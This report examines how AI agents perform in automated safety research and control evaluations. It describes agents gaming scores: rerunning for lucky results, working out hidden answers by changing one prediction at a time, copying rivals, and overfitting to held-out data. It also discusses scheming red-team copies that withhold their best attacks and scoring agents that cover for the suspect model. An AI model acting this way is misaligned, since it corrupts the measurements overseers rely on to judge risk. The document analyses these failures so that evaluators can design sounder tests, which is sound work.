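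The score combined three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A model that went from 60% to 80% would get 0.5. The evaluator then took the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. This made it harder for an agent to do well by exploiting the quirks of a single test. The researchers also hid an additional benchmark from the agents to check whether the improvements were real.

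For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods the researchers chose for further testing also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size. Separately, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

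Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it was partly luck. Still, agents that can try that many methods for a few hundred dollars are useful.

The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods (2.4%), and 26 of those involved rerunning the same thing in the hope of a luckier score. None of the 39 became a reported result. All ten reported methods passed the check for side effects, even though they all made the model somewhat worse at following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of the failures. The check had so few test questions that it could reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

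In an earlier Anthropic experiment, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents to find ways of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learnt from correct answers. Two researchers reached 0.23 after spending seven days adjusting known methods, while the agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

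One of the agents' best ideas produced no significant improvement when the researchers tried it on a production model. The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers predicted. For example, they worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says the company chose this problem because it has a single objective measure of success, and that most alignment problems are much less neat. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

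A smaller experiment by another group shows how easily people can misread a rising score. A handful of Claude agents had to teach a model some invented combinations of concepts without making it less coherent. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge, who knew the task well, reported that the run had been successful. At intervals, the group had copied the agents' conversations and used the copies to ask the agents what they were trying to do. One agent had abandoned its own work to copy a rival's. Another was optimising directly for the score on the held-out data. A third had decided that this score was mostly noise and had submitted more than ten near-identical entries, hoping that one would score well by chance.

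The cheating did not spoil the result, but the researcher hadn't noticed it. In a different run by the same group, the agents reached the maximum score almost immediately and then invented harder tests. The group considered this its most successful run. It gives Ngo's view some support, though the group's only evidence that it wasn't a fluke is a single rerun.

None of these agents attacked a safeguard or had to measure a model that was deliberately hiding its abilities. People chose the failures and built or approved the scores beforehand. The results are a good reason to try agents on the steps in the table that have a score, but they don't show that agents could define harm or decide when a red team has done enough.

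AI agents' habit of hoping for a lucky result would matter in a control evaluation. Suppose an agent working for the blue team submits fifty near-identical safeguards, each of which lets through 5% of attacks on average, and the evaluators test each against 100 attacks. There is about an 85% chance that at least one safeguard will let through no more than one attack. If the evaluators report that result, they will estimate the risk at 1% or less when it is actually 5%. They can avoid this by retesting the best-scoring safeguard on new attacks that the agent cannot influence.

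### Mistakes that nobody is able to check

Bowkis and colleagues at AISI argue that automated research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no agent was scheming. They distinguish *crisp* tasks, where success is clear and experts agree on the right answer, from *fuzzy* ones. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. Few people could define exactly what a bus looks like, for example, but almost everyone can recognize one in a photograph. The dangerous tasks are those where human judgment is systematically wrong, so even careful reviewers approve mistakes.

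They think two such tasks are especially important. The first is deciding what a test implies about a property researchers can't measure directly, such as whether a model would behave well when the stakes were high. The second is combining many pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason. If ten papers each suggest that a new model isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave, they are much weaker evidence than ten independent results.

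People make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes to be harder to find. Training rewards agents for work that reviewers approve, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming, and a reviewer might not think to check the name. Agents produce more research than people can read carefully, and some of their arguments may become too difficult for people to follow. In most sciences, later experiments would expose the errors, but here the developer might discover its mistake only after deploying a dangerous model.

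The argument is weaker against control evaluations than against the research it mainly targets. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with estimates of whether the next model is scheming. A control evaluation assumes that it is, and much of the evidence consists of counts. If an agent claims to have found an attack that removes a manuscript's entry, the library can check whether the entry is gone. Chen and colleagues defend their own work similarly, since they used a benchmark, not a fallible reviewer, to decide whether a method had succeeded. But somebody still has to combine the counts with evidence about the detector, the test tasks and the red team in a safety case. If agents running on one model produced all of this evidence, they may have made the same mistake throughout.

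Carlsmith is more hopeful. He thinks agents could do a huge amount of empirical work on how to check conceptual research. For instance, they could insert subtle mistakes into arguments and test which kinds of help allow people to find them. Evaluators could run the same test on safety cases. If reviewers working with an AI assistant found 45 of 50 planted flaws, and reviewers working alone found 20, the assistant would be worth using. But this result would be only weak evidence of how well reviewers would find flaws that nobody had thought to plant.

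### How much ten opinions are worth

Researchers have measured shared mistakes among language models that judge other models' answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten judges choose the better of two responses to each of 1,133 prompts. The judges were five models, each with two styles of instruction. If *ρ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then *n* judges are worth about

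n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. The correlation was 0.206, so the ten judges were worth 10/2.85, or about 3.5. The formula has a ceiling of 1/ρ, which means that at this level of correlation even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five.

More capable judges were more accurate but shared more of their mistakes. Three leading models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have with independent errors. When two judges differed only in their random training seed, their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

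*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that models share more errors when they are more accurate, and when they come from the same developer or have the same base architecture. Using models from several companies may still help evaluators less than they hope. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models.

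These figures describe how precisely a group of judges measures an average. A red team differs because only one member has to find a weakness, but shared mistakes still matter a great deal. Suppose ten agents search the library's safeguards, and each has a 50% chance of missing a serious weakness. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. But if there is a 30% chance that the weakness lies in a blind spot common to all ten, the chance that they all miss it is about 30%, even if each agent's overall chance of missing it is still 50%.

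If the evaluators initially thought there was a 20% chance of a serious weakness and the agents found nothing, they could lower their estimate to about one in 4,000 if the searches were independent. With the shared blind spot, the chance would still be about 7%. Testing the agents individually would not reveal the difference, because each agent would perform equally well in both cases.

### When the red team shares the suspect's weights

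The cheapest capable red team is often a set of copies of the model under test. They would be ideal in one respect, because the red team only has to be as good as the model at finding attacks. This makes shared blind spots less worrying than they first appear. If the copies try hard and have plenty of time, an attack that none of them can find is probably one the model wouldn't find either.

AI agents used as a red team may not be trying to find the best attacks. A control evaluation assumes that the suspect model is scheming, so its evaluators can hardly assume that copies with the same weights are loyal. Scheming copies would have good reason to report a few minor attacks and withhold the best ones. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious weakness. If a loyal red team that would find it nine times in ten finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2.4%. If the copies would report nothing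 whether or not they had found it, the chance stays at 20%. Training the copies with rewards for successful attacks would not solve the problem, because they could hold back during training too.

If a copy of the suspect model finds an attack that works, the evaluators can run the attack and count the missing entries, whatever the copy's motives. They can therefore use copies to raise their estimate of the risk, but not to lower it.

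Using agents to score the test requires even more caution. If the scoring agent shares the suspect's weights, it may miss harm that the suspect also failed to recognise, or it may deliberately cover for the suspect. Either would make the safeguards look better than they are.

Weaker trusted models can be useful even when their individual results look poor. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of smaller open ones. Adding five of the smaller models to a panel of six leading ones made it equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for three of the leading models alone. Variety probably helps a red team more than a panel of judges, because a red team's weak members can't outvote a strong one that has found a working attack.

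The library could measure how much the agents' failures overlap before paying for more agents. Suppose it plants forty weaknesses in its test safeguards, and two agents each find twenty. If their failures are independent and the weaknesses are equally hard to find, about ten should escape both agents. If eighteen escape both, the second agent has found only two that the first missed, and the library would do better to spend the money on a person or a very different model.
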